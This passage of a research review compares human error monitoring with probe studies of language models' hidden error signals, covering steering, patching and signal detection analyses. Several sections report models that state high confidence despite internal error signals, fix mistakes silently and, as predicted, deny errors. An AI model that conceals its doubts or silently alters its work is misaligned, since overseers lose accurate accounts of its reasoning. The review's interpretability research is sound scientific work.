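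Caution and distraction probably both affect how people respond after an error. Vidal and colleagues describe an experiment by Jentzsch and Dudschig in which accuracy fell when the next stimulus came soon after an error but tended to rise when it came later. Schiffler, Bengtsson and Lundqvist (2017), in *The Sustained Influence of an Error on Future Decision-Making*, analysed more than 5,800 people doing a visual search task. After an error, the threshold rose and stayed higher for several trials, while drift rate and accuracy fell at first.

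Distraction may even make people more careful. In *The Pupillary Orienting Response Predicts Adaptive Behavioral Adjustment after Errors*, Murphy, van Moort and Nieuwenhuis (2016) left long gaps between trials and found that when an error made a person's pupils widen more, they slowed down more and were more likely to be right on the next trial.

But people don't always recover from an error, even with enough time. In *People are more error-prone after committing an error*, Adkins, Zhang and Lee (2024) had people respond at a fixed moment and showed them the stimulus 0 to 2 seconds beforehand. People were less accurate after an error even when they had more than a second to prepare. The researchers also estimated how often people gave the correct response once they had prepared it. After an error, this fell from 96% to 91% in the experiment with no pause between trials, but by only 1 or 2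 percentage points with a one-second pause. The extra mistakes tended to repeat the previous one.

People sometimes detect an error but fail to adjust. *Oops!.. I did it again* (Hajcak and Simons, 2008) examined cases where people made two errors in a row. According to *Context Specificity of Post-Error and Post-Conflict Cognitive Control Adjustments*, the brain responded normally to the first error, but people slowed down less than usual before the second. Hajcak and Simons interpreted this as an occasional failure to adjust. If models register errors without acting on them, this is a close human parallel, although in people it seems to happen only occasionally.

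### When the screen hides or invents an error

In 2010, Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump found a way to separate typists' reports from their typing. Skilled typists typed words while a computer changed some of what appeared on the screen, correcting some of their errors and inserting errors into some words they had typed correctly.

| What the typist typed | What the screen showed | What the typist tended to report | Typing speed afterwards |
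|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong word | The right word | No error | Slower |
| The right word | A wrong word | An error | Not slower |

The typists took credit for the computer's corrections and accepted blame for its errors, but they slowed down only after their own errors. Logan and Crump explain this with two control loops, an inner one that controls the keystrokes and an outer one that checks the words on the screen. *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* cites a later study by Snyder and colleagues in which typists again slowed down only after real errors.

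These results are the best evidence that people can adjust to an error without reporting it. They don't prove that typists were unaware of the errors the computer corrected. A typist could have felt a finger slip, seen the right word on the screen and concluded that the feeling was wrong.

*Slowing after Observed Error Transfers across Tasks* found that people also slowed down after watching someone else make an error, with no change in accuracy.

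### Doubt about a tempting answer

Most of the errors above are slips by people who knew what to do. Reasoning models also make mistakes of a different kind, where a plausible but wrong line of thought leads to the answer. The closest human research uses problems with a tempting wrong answer, such as this one:

*A group contains 995 librarians and 5 stunt performers. Robin, picked at random from the group, loves heights and danger. Is Robin more likely to be a librarian or a stunt performer?*

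Many people choose "stunt performer" because of the description, although librarians far outnumber stunt performers in the group. In a control version, the group has 995 stunt performers and 5 librarians, so the description and the numbers both point to "stunt performer".

De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011), in *Biased but in Doubt*, asked people how confident they were in their answers to problems like this. People who gave the tempting wrong answer were less confident than when they gave the same kind of answer on control problems. Confidence was also lower on problems where people wrongly judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. De Neys and colleagues concluded that people detect the conflict but fail to set the tempting answer aside. Younger reasoners did not show this drop in confidence.

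Critics questioned whether this would happen with less extreme numbers. Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler reported in 2012 that people took longer to give the tempting answer only when the numbers were extreme, as in 995 to 5. *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* later found the effect with moderate numbers too. People who gave the tempting answer were slower, less confident, and slower to state their confidence.

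A drop in confidence may also show only that someone noticed two conflicting cues, without knowing which to follow. *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* compared standard problems with versions where relying on the numbers was wrong. In three of its experiments, people who followed the numbers on the standard problems also tended to follow them on the altered ones, with correlations of about 0.5. So some people who get the standard problem right may be applying a rule without checking whether it fits.

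In 2018, Frey, Johnson and De Neys looked at individuals rather than group averages and found that some people who give the tempting answer show no sign of detecting a conflict. An average can hide this. If 70% of people lose 15 percentage points of confidence and the other 30% lose none, average confidence still drops by 10.5 points. Likewise, a model could show signs of doubt on average while missing a large share of its errors.

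### Six predictions for models

An error can go unreported because of weak evidence or a strict criterion, and signal detection theory separates the two. If *H* is the share of wrong answers that someone flags as wrong, and *F* is the share of right answers that they flag by mistake, then

sensitivity *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. A model that flags 50% of its wrong answers and 16% of its right ones has a *d′* of 1 and a *c* of 0.5. If a stricter instruction makes it flag 84% and 50% instead, *d′* is still 1 but *c* is −0.5. The model now catches many more errors, but it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. At the other extreme, Pinet and Nozari had to exclude a typist who never reported an error at all, which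 gave a *d′* of zero and a very high criterion of 2.82.

If models monitor their errors in roughly the way people do, the human research suggests six predictions.

1. A probe should pick up many errors that the model never mentions, just as unnoticed errors in people can produce an ERN. The prediction fails if those errors score no higher than correct steps on equally hard problems.

2. Models should sometimes fix a wrong step without acknowledging it, and deny having made a mistake when asked. If they rewrite correct steps just as often, these changes are more likely random variation than correction.

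3. Models should sometimes report an error that left no early signal, for example when a final total turns out to be impossible. People can likewise recognise an error from a rule without a normal ERN. It would count against this if a probe, reading the hidden state just after each mistake, could already identify nearly every error the model later reports.

4. Asking a model to flag any possible mistake should shift its criterion but leave *d′* roughly unchanged. A large rise in *d′* would suggest that the request made the model check its work again, rather than report a signal it already had.

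5. After making an error, a model should behave differently even if it says nothing about it. It might write more, recheck earlier steps or become less certain about its next ones. Finding no difference from what follows a correct step of similar difficulty would count against this. A failure to become more accurate would not, because people often don't either.

6. A model's reports should follow the visible text. If researchers remove an error from its reasoning trace, it should say that it made none, and if they insert one, it should accept the error as its own. It would count against this if the model regularly disowned inserted errors or reported errors that were no longer in the text.

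It is not obvious in advance which behaviour to look for when testing the fifth prediction. Ritz and colleagues note that one error can lead to several adjustments at once, such as more caution and less attention to distractions. In *Cortical beta power reflects decision dynamics*, for example, people were slower, more accurate and less influenced by the distracting flankers after errors. Researchers who measure only the length of a model's text could miss a change in which information it relies on. They also need to avoid the problem with measuring post-error slowing, because models make more errors on hard problems and may write more on them anyway.

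The sixth prediction is a weaker test than it looks. A typist's movements and memory provide a record of the real keystrokes that is separate from the screen. A language model computes its hidden states from the text, so if researchers remove an error and run the model on the edited version, the model retains no trace of the error. It will then fail to report the error whether or not it has two loops of control.

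Patching would come closer to Logan and Crump's experiment. Researchers could show the model the corrected text but copy in hidden states from the run that contained the error. If the model rechecked its work more often but still reported no error, its behaviour would resemble the typists'. If it also reported an error, its report would depend at least partly on the internal signal.

Inserted errors are a fairer test without patching, because the model may have given a high probability to a different token just before the insertion. The hidden state from that moment is still available to later tokens, so the model could in principle detect the mismatch between the token it predicted and the one inserted. Its own errors are often tokens to which it gave a high probability, and those produce no such mismatch. A model might therefore respond more strongly to inserted errors than to its own,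 whereas Logan and Crump's typists slowed down only after their own.

### Limits of the analogy

An ERN is an average over many trials, aligned to a movement, and researchers use the correct answers only to sort the trials. Training a probe uses them to search for the combination of model activations that best separates right from wrong, so a probe is more likely than an ERN to pick up something that merely goes along with errors.

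A closer human equivalent of a probe is a classifier trained on EEG, like the one Kirschner and colleagues used. A probe could be more accurate than such a classifier even if models monitor themselves no better than people do. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a blurred mixture of activity from many brain cells, while researchers can read every number in a model's hidden state.

Researchers can also read a probe at any token, before or after the mistake. If they tried many tokens and layers and reported only the best result, they would exaggerate how well the probe works, unless they checked that result on new data.

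Some brain responses to errors don't depend on a movement. In *Neural Bases of Unconscious Error Detection in a Chinese Anagram Solution Task*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2016) showed 20 students scrambled Chinese characters, half of which contained a small flaw. When students missed the flaw, their brains produced a stronger negative wave 300 to 400 milliseconds after the character appeared than when they spotted it or when there was no flaw. The study is small, and the experimenters made the errors, so they are closer to errors injected into a model's reasoning than to a model's own errors.

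Another difference is that a person can keep processing a stimulus after responding, without doing anything visible. A standard language model does a fixed sequence of computations for each token and can do more only by writing more tokens. Its nearest equivalent to post-error slowing is therefore extra text, but a model may also write extra text because it learned that style in training.

The largest difference between people and models may be in what they know when they make an error. In most of the human experiments, people had the information they needed to respond correctly and slipped under time pressure. Slowing down or processing the stimulus for longer can help with such errors, but not when someone doesn't know the answer. A model that writes a wrong sum may never have computed the right one, so the fairest test of these predictions uses problems that the model usually gets right.

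## The view that models register errors they do not act on

On this view, models monitor their errors to some extent but lack the control to act on what they detect. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that studies disagree about how well models can judge their own work. The most direct evidence for the view comes from probes that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones even when the model's text shows no doubt.

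### Early probes for truth

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When its Lying*, trained a small classifier on the hidden states of language models as they read or wrote statements. On test sentences that were half true and half false, the classifier labelled 71% to 83% correctly, depending on the model. This shows only that a statement's truth can be decoded from the hidden states, which is a weaker claim than the title's claim that the model knows when it is lying.

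Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, looked for where in an answer a probe can best detect whether the answer is correct. Earlier researchers had usually probed the last token, but Orgad and colleagues got better results from the token that gives the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this change raised the probe's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, already scored 0.76 on trivia, so probes partly detect how likely the model is to succeed.

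The probe chooses among answers to the same question much better than chance, which it could not do by forecasting from the question's difficulty whether the model would be right. In one experiment, the model answered each question 30 times and the probe chose one of the answers. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, and the probe chose Blaenavon, which is correct. On trivia questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, the probe chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 15% for random choice. On similar mathematics problems, the figures were 82% and 20%.

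But on kinds of task they weren't trained on, the probes seldom did better than a simple measure based on the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of truth rather than a universal one. In humans, by contrast, a classifier trained on errors of movement also worked on errors in silent thought.

### Models trained on synthetic mathematics

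Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained their own models on computer-generated word problems, so they could identify every wrong step with certainty. The training data contained only correct solutions. Each step of a solution calculated one quantity. The models' most common mistake was to start on a quantity before calculating the quantities it depended on, such as a school's total number of backpacks before the number in each classroom.

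The researchers trained a probe to predict whether a quantity could be computed yet, just after the model had named it as the next one to work out. The probe was 99% accurate when they tried every possible quantity at that point, but it detected only about 60% of the first mistakes in the models' own solutions. Both figures can be true because the models' own mistakes were a small share of all the cases. The gap is what one would expect if models register inserted errors better than their own. The researchers also slightly adjusted the model's input layer while training the probe, which gave it some help.

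An earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), by the same group, emphasised the mistakes that the probe misses. It traced the models' errors mainly to hidden states that wrongly marked a quantity as ready or necessary. The group could predict some of these errors before the model wrote its first step.

A model can start on a quantity even when a hidden state shows that the quantity isn't ready. Ye and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model first has to choose among many quantities, and can examine one more closely only after naming it. This is similar to Rabbitt's account of people, in which evidence that arrives after a hasty decision reveals the mistake.

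The researchers then used the probe to correct the models. Whenever it flagged a step, they deleted the step and had the model write another, up to ten times per solution. On one set of the hardest problems, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector raised accuracy considerably more, so the gain was small partly because the probe missed some mistakes.

Training on corrected mistakes worked much better. The researchers inserted errors into about half of the steps in the training solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step. Models trained this way from the start solved 95% of the same problems, even though they saw fewer problems in total. Light additional training on such data did little for a model first trained on error-free solutions.

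Ye and colleagues concluded that models learn to detect errors with almost no extra training, while learning to correct them requires separate training. That would explain how a model could develop monitoring without control. People usually delete the mistakes they notice while writing, so ordinary text contains few examples of an error followed by its correction.

### The right digit behind a wrong sum

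Ye and colleagues kept the arithmetic in their problems easy, while Sun and colleagues studied arithmetic itself, using three-digit additions. Gemma 2 2B got only 1.04% of about 320,000 sums wrong, and all but one of those errors involved the hundreds digit. The errors look more like slips than ignorance, so they can fairly be compared with the errors in the human experiments.

The researchers first trained probes to read the hundreds digit that the model was about to write. Probes with separate weights for each digit worked, as did one that treated the digits as positions around a circle, like hours on a clock. In the last few layers, these probes were right about 92% of the time. A probe that multiplied the hidden state by a single set of weights to get a number from 0 to 9 didn't work.

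The same kinds of probe also exceeded 90% accuracy when trained to read the correct digit instead. The model got half of the sums wrong, so even a probe that was right on every sum the model got right would have to be right on at least 80% of the others to reach 90% overall. So in most cases where the model wrote a wrong digit, a probe could recover the correct one.

A flexible probe might find the correct sum by doing the addition itself, since the hidden state at the equals sign contains information about both numbers. To test this, the researchers looked at the fifth layer, where probes could read individual digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have found the correct sum there too, but they could read it well only in much later layers.

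This makes it unlikely that the probes computed the correct result entirely by themselves, although they may have done part of the computation. Sun and colleagues cautiously claim that the model holds "partial, noisy information" about the correct result, which the probe refines and the model does not fully use. In the brick example, the hidden state might favour an 8 while also containing evidence for a 7. This resembles the conflict theory of the ERN, in which the right and wrong responses are active together, but nobody has shown that anything in the model responds to the conflict.

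Detectors trained to predict whether the model's digit would be wrong were mostly above 90% accurate, and some approached 95%. Without further training, they were about 85% accurate on addition steps within word problems. When the model wrote its steps in ordinary sentences instead of a fixed format, the best detector was 72% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Information about errors seems to carry over from isolated sums to reasoning, but it becomes harder to detect as the text becomes more natural.

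### Intermediate answers in reasoning models

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write something like "wait", and try again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used these repeated attempts to study many answers within a single reasoning trace. They tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, and five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. They split each trace wherever the model changed course, had another language model extract and mark the answer in each part, and trained a probe to predict that mark from the hidden state at the end of the part.

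For an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, the probes' AUROC was 0.82 on grade-school word problems, 0.84 on competition mathematics and 0.67 on logic puzzles. For one 32-billion-parameter model, it exceeded 0.9 on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Most of the probes were also well calibrated, so about 80% of the answers they rated 80% likely to be correct were correct. On competition mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model's probe scores differed from the actual success rate by an average of 3 percentage points.

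Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. Accuracy was 79% at the end of a part and only 14 percentage points lower a tenth of the way in. But about 77% of the intermediate answers in the training data were correct, so a rule that always guessed "correct" would be about as accurate. The AUROC is better evidence, because that rule would score only 0.5.

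The probes worked much worse on a similar Llama model that had not been trained to write long reasoning traces. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this training strengthens the signal. If so, errors may be easiest to decode in the models that write the most checks and corrections.

They concluded that models encode correctness but "fail to exploit it". They reasoned that the models kept checking answers that the probe already rated as almost certainly right, so stopping them early shortened the output without reducing accuracy. This is evidence that models waste effort after reaching a correct answer. It doesn't show whether they ignore signs that an answer is wrong, and the study did not test whether they rechecked wrong answers more often than right ones.

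### Confident text, high error scores

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for this view in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had nine models solve competition mathematics problems in numbered steps, and counted a trace as wrong if its final answer was wrong. For each model, they used 100 problems to train a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of each trace. They also tested the probes for five of the models on 200 new problems. The cross-validated figures below come from the original 100 problems, with the probe repeatedly trained on four-fifths of them and tested on the rest.

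| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, cross-validated | AUROC, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.956 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |

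Most of the paper concerns the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 200 new problems, its probe scored 0.953, compared with 0.823 for checking whether five sampled answers agreed and 0.674 for the model's own confidence ratings. The distilled DeepSeek model, the only reasoning model in the study, reached 0.852. Yuan and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't remove the hidden signal, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the distilled models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces.

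The probes were much weaker for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models. Yuan and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models make fewer and less systematic errors, which are harder to separate from correct reasoning, and that larger models represent errors more clearly. But the 72-billion model solved only half as many problems as the 14-billion one, which is surprising for a much larger model of the same family. The researchers capped traces at 512 or 1,024 tokens, depending on the run. If the larger models often ran out of space, their unfinished traces would count as wrong, and a probe could recognise them without any information about mistakes. Such a simple difference would also help explain why the 3-billion model's probe reached 0.917 with only ten training problems.

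After each solution, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The average was 4.87 for correct traces and 4.55 for wrong ones. In one wrong trace, the model had to work out how much milk 52 cows give in a week if each gives 5 litres a day. It correctly calculated 260 litres a day but then multiplied by 30 instead of 7, and it rated its confidence 5 out of 5. The probe gave the trace an error score of 0.93.

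In signal detection terms, these high ratings could reflect a very strict criterion for admitting doubt. That alone would not lower the ratings' AUROC, which depends only on how they rank the answers. But when nearly every answer gets a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, many answers tie. Suppose a model gives a 5 to 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, and a 4 to the rest. About two-thirds of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer then tie, and the AUROC is only 0.60. So the coarse scale, rather than information the model could not report, may explain some of the difference between the probe and the ratings.

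Yuan and colleagues call a trace unfaithful if the model rates its confidence at 4 or 5 and the probe's error score is above 0.5. By this definition, 65% of the wrong traces were unfaithful. Since the model was confident in nearly every trace, this figure mostly reflects how many wrong traces the probe caught. They don't report the share of correct traces that meet both conditions, which would show how often the probe wrongly flags a correct trace.

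### What the first step reveals

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the information was also visible in the text by comparing two classifiers on the first step of the reasoning. One used the hidden state at the end of that step and scored 0.787. The other used the words, with more weight on rarer ones, and scored 0.590. Correct and wrong traces were similar in length and in how many numbers they contained, and almost none contained expressions of doubt. The researchers interpret the gap of about 0.20 as information that the model conceals.

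The gap is uncertain, partly because the hidden-state score comes from 89 traces and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.84. On the same traces, a probe at the end of the full solution scored 0.80, well below the 0.953 reported elsewhere in the paper. A classifier that weighs individual words also can't check arithmetic or follow an argument. Anyone who reads the milk problem can see that a week does not have 30 days, but such a classifier can't detect the error. A fairer comparison would use a strong language model to judge the text.

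The first step of the milk problem was correct, and the mistake came in the second. If a probe had predicted failure from the first step, it would have been predicting a later error rather than detecting an existing one. Problem difficulty does not fully explain the scores, however, because Yuan and colleagues found that wrong traces scored higher than right ones on the same problem in several models.

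How the error scores changed over a trace also varied between models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect traces was largest at the first step, at 0.41. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the trace. This growth is more like the human Pe, which seems to reflect evidence of an error building up over time. It is also easier to interpret as a response to mistakes, because the gap grows as the model has more opportunity to make them.

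### Four attempts to use the signal

If a model detects its errors without acting on them, researchers might be able to use that detection to correct them. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of doing this with the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models.

They started with steering. With *w* as the direction of the probe's weights, scaled to a length of 1, they changed each hidden state *h* to

*h*′ = *h* − α(*h*·*w*)*w*

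This multiplies the part of the hidden state that lies along the error direction by 1 − α. Setting α to 1 removes that part, 2 reverses it, and 8 makes it seven times as large in the opposite direction. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 53% to at most 56%, then fell to 47% when α was 8. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 60% to at most 64%. On 200 problems, an accuracy of about 60% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so these gains could be due to chance. A fourfold reversal of the signal barely affected either model's accuracy, which is more telling.

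For the second attempt, they generated up to 12 solutions to each problem and chose the one with the lowest error score. With 12 solutions, the results were:

| Model | Random choice | Majority vote | Probe's choice | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56% | 75% | 62% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 75% | 70% | 91% |

The samples usually included a correct solution, but the probe was poor at finding it. It beat random choice by 6 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter model and did slightly worse than random for the 7-billion-parameter one. This is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.95 unless that score comes mostly from comparing traces on different problems, because choosing among samples requires telling right from wrong on the same problem. Orgad and colleagues' probe did this well, scoring 70% on mathematics against 57% for a majority vote, possibly because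 it read the answer tokens, where they had found the signal to be strongest, instead of the end of the trace.

The third attempt was to ask the model to review its solution and correct any errors. When the researchers did this for every problem, accuracy fell by 3 percentage points in both models, to 57% and 67%. Letting the probe choose between the original and the revision returned accuracy to its starting level. When they used the answer key to request revisions only for wrong answers, accuracy rose by just 1 point.

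With perfect detection, the 3-billion-parameter model fixed only about one in 40 of its wrong answers, and the 7-billion-parameter model about one in 30. Yuan and colleagues think this is because a model revises using the same flawed computation that produced the error. The models could solve many of these problems, since at least one of 12 fresh attempts was usually right, but they seem to have trouble recovering from a wrong solution they have already written. This is better evidence than any of the probe scores that detection and correction are separate. The result may not hold for every model, since Gemma 3 27B was right about a third of the time when it changed a wrong answer in Kumaran and colleagues' trivia experiment.

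Finally, the researchers tried patching on problems that a model solved only some of the time. They took hidden states from a correct trace and inserted them into a new attempt, either replacing the model's own states or blending the two. They also tried subtracting the error direction, as in steering.

| Change to the hidden states | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replaced with states from a correct trace | 35% | 33% |
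| 30% from the correct trace | 52% | 20% |
| 50% from the correct trace | 0% | 7% |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

Blending the hidden states evenly reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy to zero, and Yuan and colleagues report that its output became incoherent. The even blend harmed both models more than replacing the states completely, probably because the average of two hidden states can be one that the model would never produce. The collapse therefore shows that the method disrupted the models, and reveals little about the error signal.

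Subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. This result goes against the paper's conclusion, and the paper does not discuss it. All the percentages for that model are consistent with 15 problems, in which case it went from five correct answers to seven. That is weak evidence that the signal matters, but 15 problems are also too few to show that it doesn't.

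### Why Yuan and colleagues call the signal diagnostic

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". They compare it to a thermometer, which measures a fever but can't cure it. In their account, the quality of reasoning depends on computation spread across many layers, and the signal is a by-product that summarises how well the reasoning went. They contrast this with factual knowledge, where earlier researchers located particular facts inside a model and changed its answers by editing them. If their account is right, a probe could be very accurate without giving researchers anything useful to adjust.

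The interventions support the narrower conclusion that changing the signal in these ways doesn't reliably correct wrong reasoning. Yuan and colleagues measured the accuracy of final answers, but a model could also use an error signal to decide when to recheck a step or express doubt. A person who lost the feeling of having made a mistake would not get better at arithmetic, so there is little reason to expect a model to improve when it loses its error signal.

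They also didn't test whether training could teach a model to act on the signal. Results from Ye and colleagues suggest that it might, at least for small models on artificial problems. In that setting, practice at going back after a mistake raised accuracy far more than acting on a probe's output did.

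## The view that internal signals do drive correction

If internal error signals drive correction, a model should fix errors that produce a strong signal and miss those that produce a weak one, and interfering with the signal should change what the model does. The main evidence for this view comes from the trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. They tested whether Gemma 3 27B evaluates its answers using something partly separate from the process that chose them, as people do in the second-order account of human confidence.

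### The token after the answer

The model first answered each question and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A second prompt contained the question and the model's answer, followed by a line break and an instruction to verify the answer by writing Y or N. A third prompt included this verdict and an instruction to give the answer the model now believed was correct.

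Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answer to 79.2% on the second. The model always wrote its most probable token, so the improvement can't come from randomly drawing a different answer.

The researchers read the hidden state at the line break in the second prompt, after the model has processed the question and the full answer but before it processes the instruction to verify. They trained probes on these states and compared the probes' predictions with predictions based on the model's outputs. The combination in the table includes stated confidence, the probabilities of the answer's tokens and, depending on the row, either whether the answer was right or how strongly the model preferred Y to N. All figures are AUROCs.

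| What is predicted | Stated confidence | Combination | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict, on all answers | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| The verdict, on wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Whether the model changes a wrong answer | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The hidden state at the line break contains much more information about the coming verdict than the model's stated confidence does. It also contains a little information about which revisions will succeed, which nothing in the model's output predicted. This second result is modest and comes from 856 answers.

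A probe might do well just by detecting question difficulty. The researchers tested this by having the model answer each question 20 times and measuring its success rate. The probe still improved predictions after they controlled for that rate. They also note that the probe's direction was almost perpendicular to one that predicts the success rate, with a cosine of 0.007. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in 5,376 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in size.

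### A strict criterion

The model accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it flagged 2% and 32%. That gives

*d′* = z(0.32) − z(0.02) = −0.468 + 2.054 ≈ 1.59

*c* = −½ (−0.468 − 2.054) ≈ 1.26

Kumaran and colleagues report a sensitivity (d′) of 1.67 and a criterion of −1.34. Their criterion is negative because they treat accepting an answer, rather than flagging it, as the positive response. The remaining difference comes from rounding. Elsewhere they say the model flagged 30.8% of its errors, and if it flagged 1.5% of its right answers rather than 2%, the formulas give 1.67 and 1.34.

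A criterion of 1.34 is very strict. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion of 0, the model would flag 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Some strictness makes sense, since three-quarters of its answers were right. But under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a criterion of about 0.67 would give the fewest mistaken verdicts. At that level, the model would flag 56% of its errors and 7% of its right answers. About a quarter of all its errors went unflagged only because its actual criterion was stricter than 0.67.

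Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same study, had almost the same *d′*, at 1.63, but a less strict criterion of 0.83. It flagged half of its errors and 5% of its right answers. Its share of flagged errors was higher than the larger model's mostly because its criterion was less strict, so comparing only those shares would wrongly suggest that it was better at detecting its mistakes.

The probe's scores fit this view, with little overlap between the errors Gemma flagged and those it accepted. If Gemma had an error monitor with no connection to its output, the signal should be equally strong for both. The pattern looks more like a threshold, as in the leading account of the Pe. Evidence below the threshold also seems to matter. Among the wrong answers Gemma had accepted, the probe predicted which ones Gemma would later change with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.56 for the model's outputs.

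However, the researchers trained this probe on the model's verdicts, so it would give accepted errors low scores even if another direction in the same hidden state marked them as wrong. The results show that the model acts on one internal signal, which is weak on most of the errors it misses, but they don't rule out a second signal that the model doesn't use.

### Restoring and removing the signal

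Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information at the line break. They ran the second prompt for 1,000 questions, but replaced the numbers that represent the answer's tokens at the model's input with averages from other questions. The model could then barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Next, they copied in the original hidden state at one token and one layer at a time.

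| Hidden state restored | Best *d′* | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | – |
| Last token of the answer | 1.23 | 15 |
| Line break after the answer | 0.89 | 30 |
| Token after the line break | No recovery | – |
| Last token of the prompt | 1.25 | 35 |
| Answer not scrambled | 1.17 | – |

Restoring the line break alone recovered 74% of the lost sensitivity. Results across layers suggest that information moves from the answer to the line break by the middle of the network, then reaches the end of the prompt in time for the verdict. Probes could predict the verdict about as well from the token after the line break, but restoring that token had no effect. Researchers therefore need restoration tests because probes alone can't show whether a token influences the verdict.

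Removing the signal at the line break, by contrast, had little effect. When the researchers replaced the hidden state there with an average, *d′* changed by at most 0.06 at any layer. Doing the same to the last answer token in the early and middle layers destroyed the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. By layer 27 the effect was weaker, leaving *d′* at 0.82, but averaging both tokens at that layer reduced it to 0.31. So the line break carries information that the model can use, but the last answer token carries much of it too, and the model can manage with either. Experimenters who removed only one copy could wrongly conclude that the signal had no effect.

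The patching result doesn't show whether the later layers read a judgement already made at the line break or recovered the answer from it and judged it afresh. Patching copies the whole hidden state, which may include the answer itself. The probe's success before the verification instruction makes it plausible that the judgement was already there.

The experiment also measured verdicts rather than corrections. Gemma changed nearly all the errors it had flagged, but its own "N" verdict was already in the prompt, and that alone could have caused the changes.

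### When there is a better answer to give

Gemma corrected only about a third of the wrong answers it revised. On the view that signals drive correction, this is because the model often has no better answer to give. In another experiment that supports this view, Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma wrong answers that another model, GPT-4o, had written for 1,929 questions. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of those from an unrelated subject, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions. When it replaced one of GPT-4o's answers, the new answer was right 83% to 89% of the time.

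Gemma could already answer most of these questions correctly, whereas its own errors came from questions it had failed. That difference could explain both the better detection and the better correction, even if Gemma checks its own answers just as strictly. The number of possible answers also affects how often a revision is right. In a task with only three labels, about 90% of Gemma's revisions after flagging an error were right, but choosing at random between the two remaining labels would have been right half the time.

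### Mistakes written into a reasoning trace

Unlike trivia answers, the outputs studied in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) include a reasoning trace that the model can revisit. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the start of a trace ending in an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and the reasoning model continued from there. In one problem, someone collects 16 eggs, uses 3 and then 4, and sells the rest for $2 each. The model's trace continued from the false sum to a total of $20, but its final answer used 7 eggs instead of 6 and gave the correct $18, without mentioning the change.

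On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer after a wrong trace in 55% to 77% of cases. They corrected the mistake within the trace in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the mistake within the trace in 43% of cases and only in the final answer in another 20%. Phan and colleagues call correction that appears only in the final answer "hidden self-correction" and argue that the models detect the mistake internally.

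The researchers tested two other explanations for the recovery. To check whether the models had memorised the answers, they used newly written problems, and the models recovered in 49% to 72% of cases. To check whether the models were ignoring the trace and solving the problem again, they removed the question and left only the faulty trace. The distilled models still recovered in 41% to 67% of cases.

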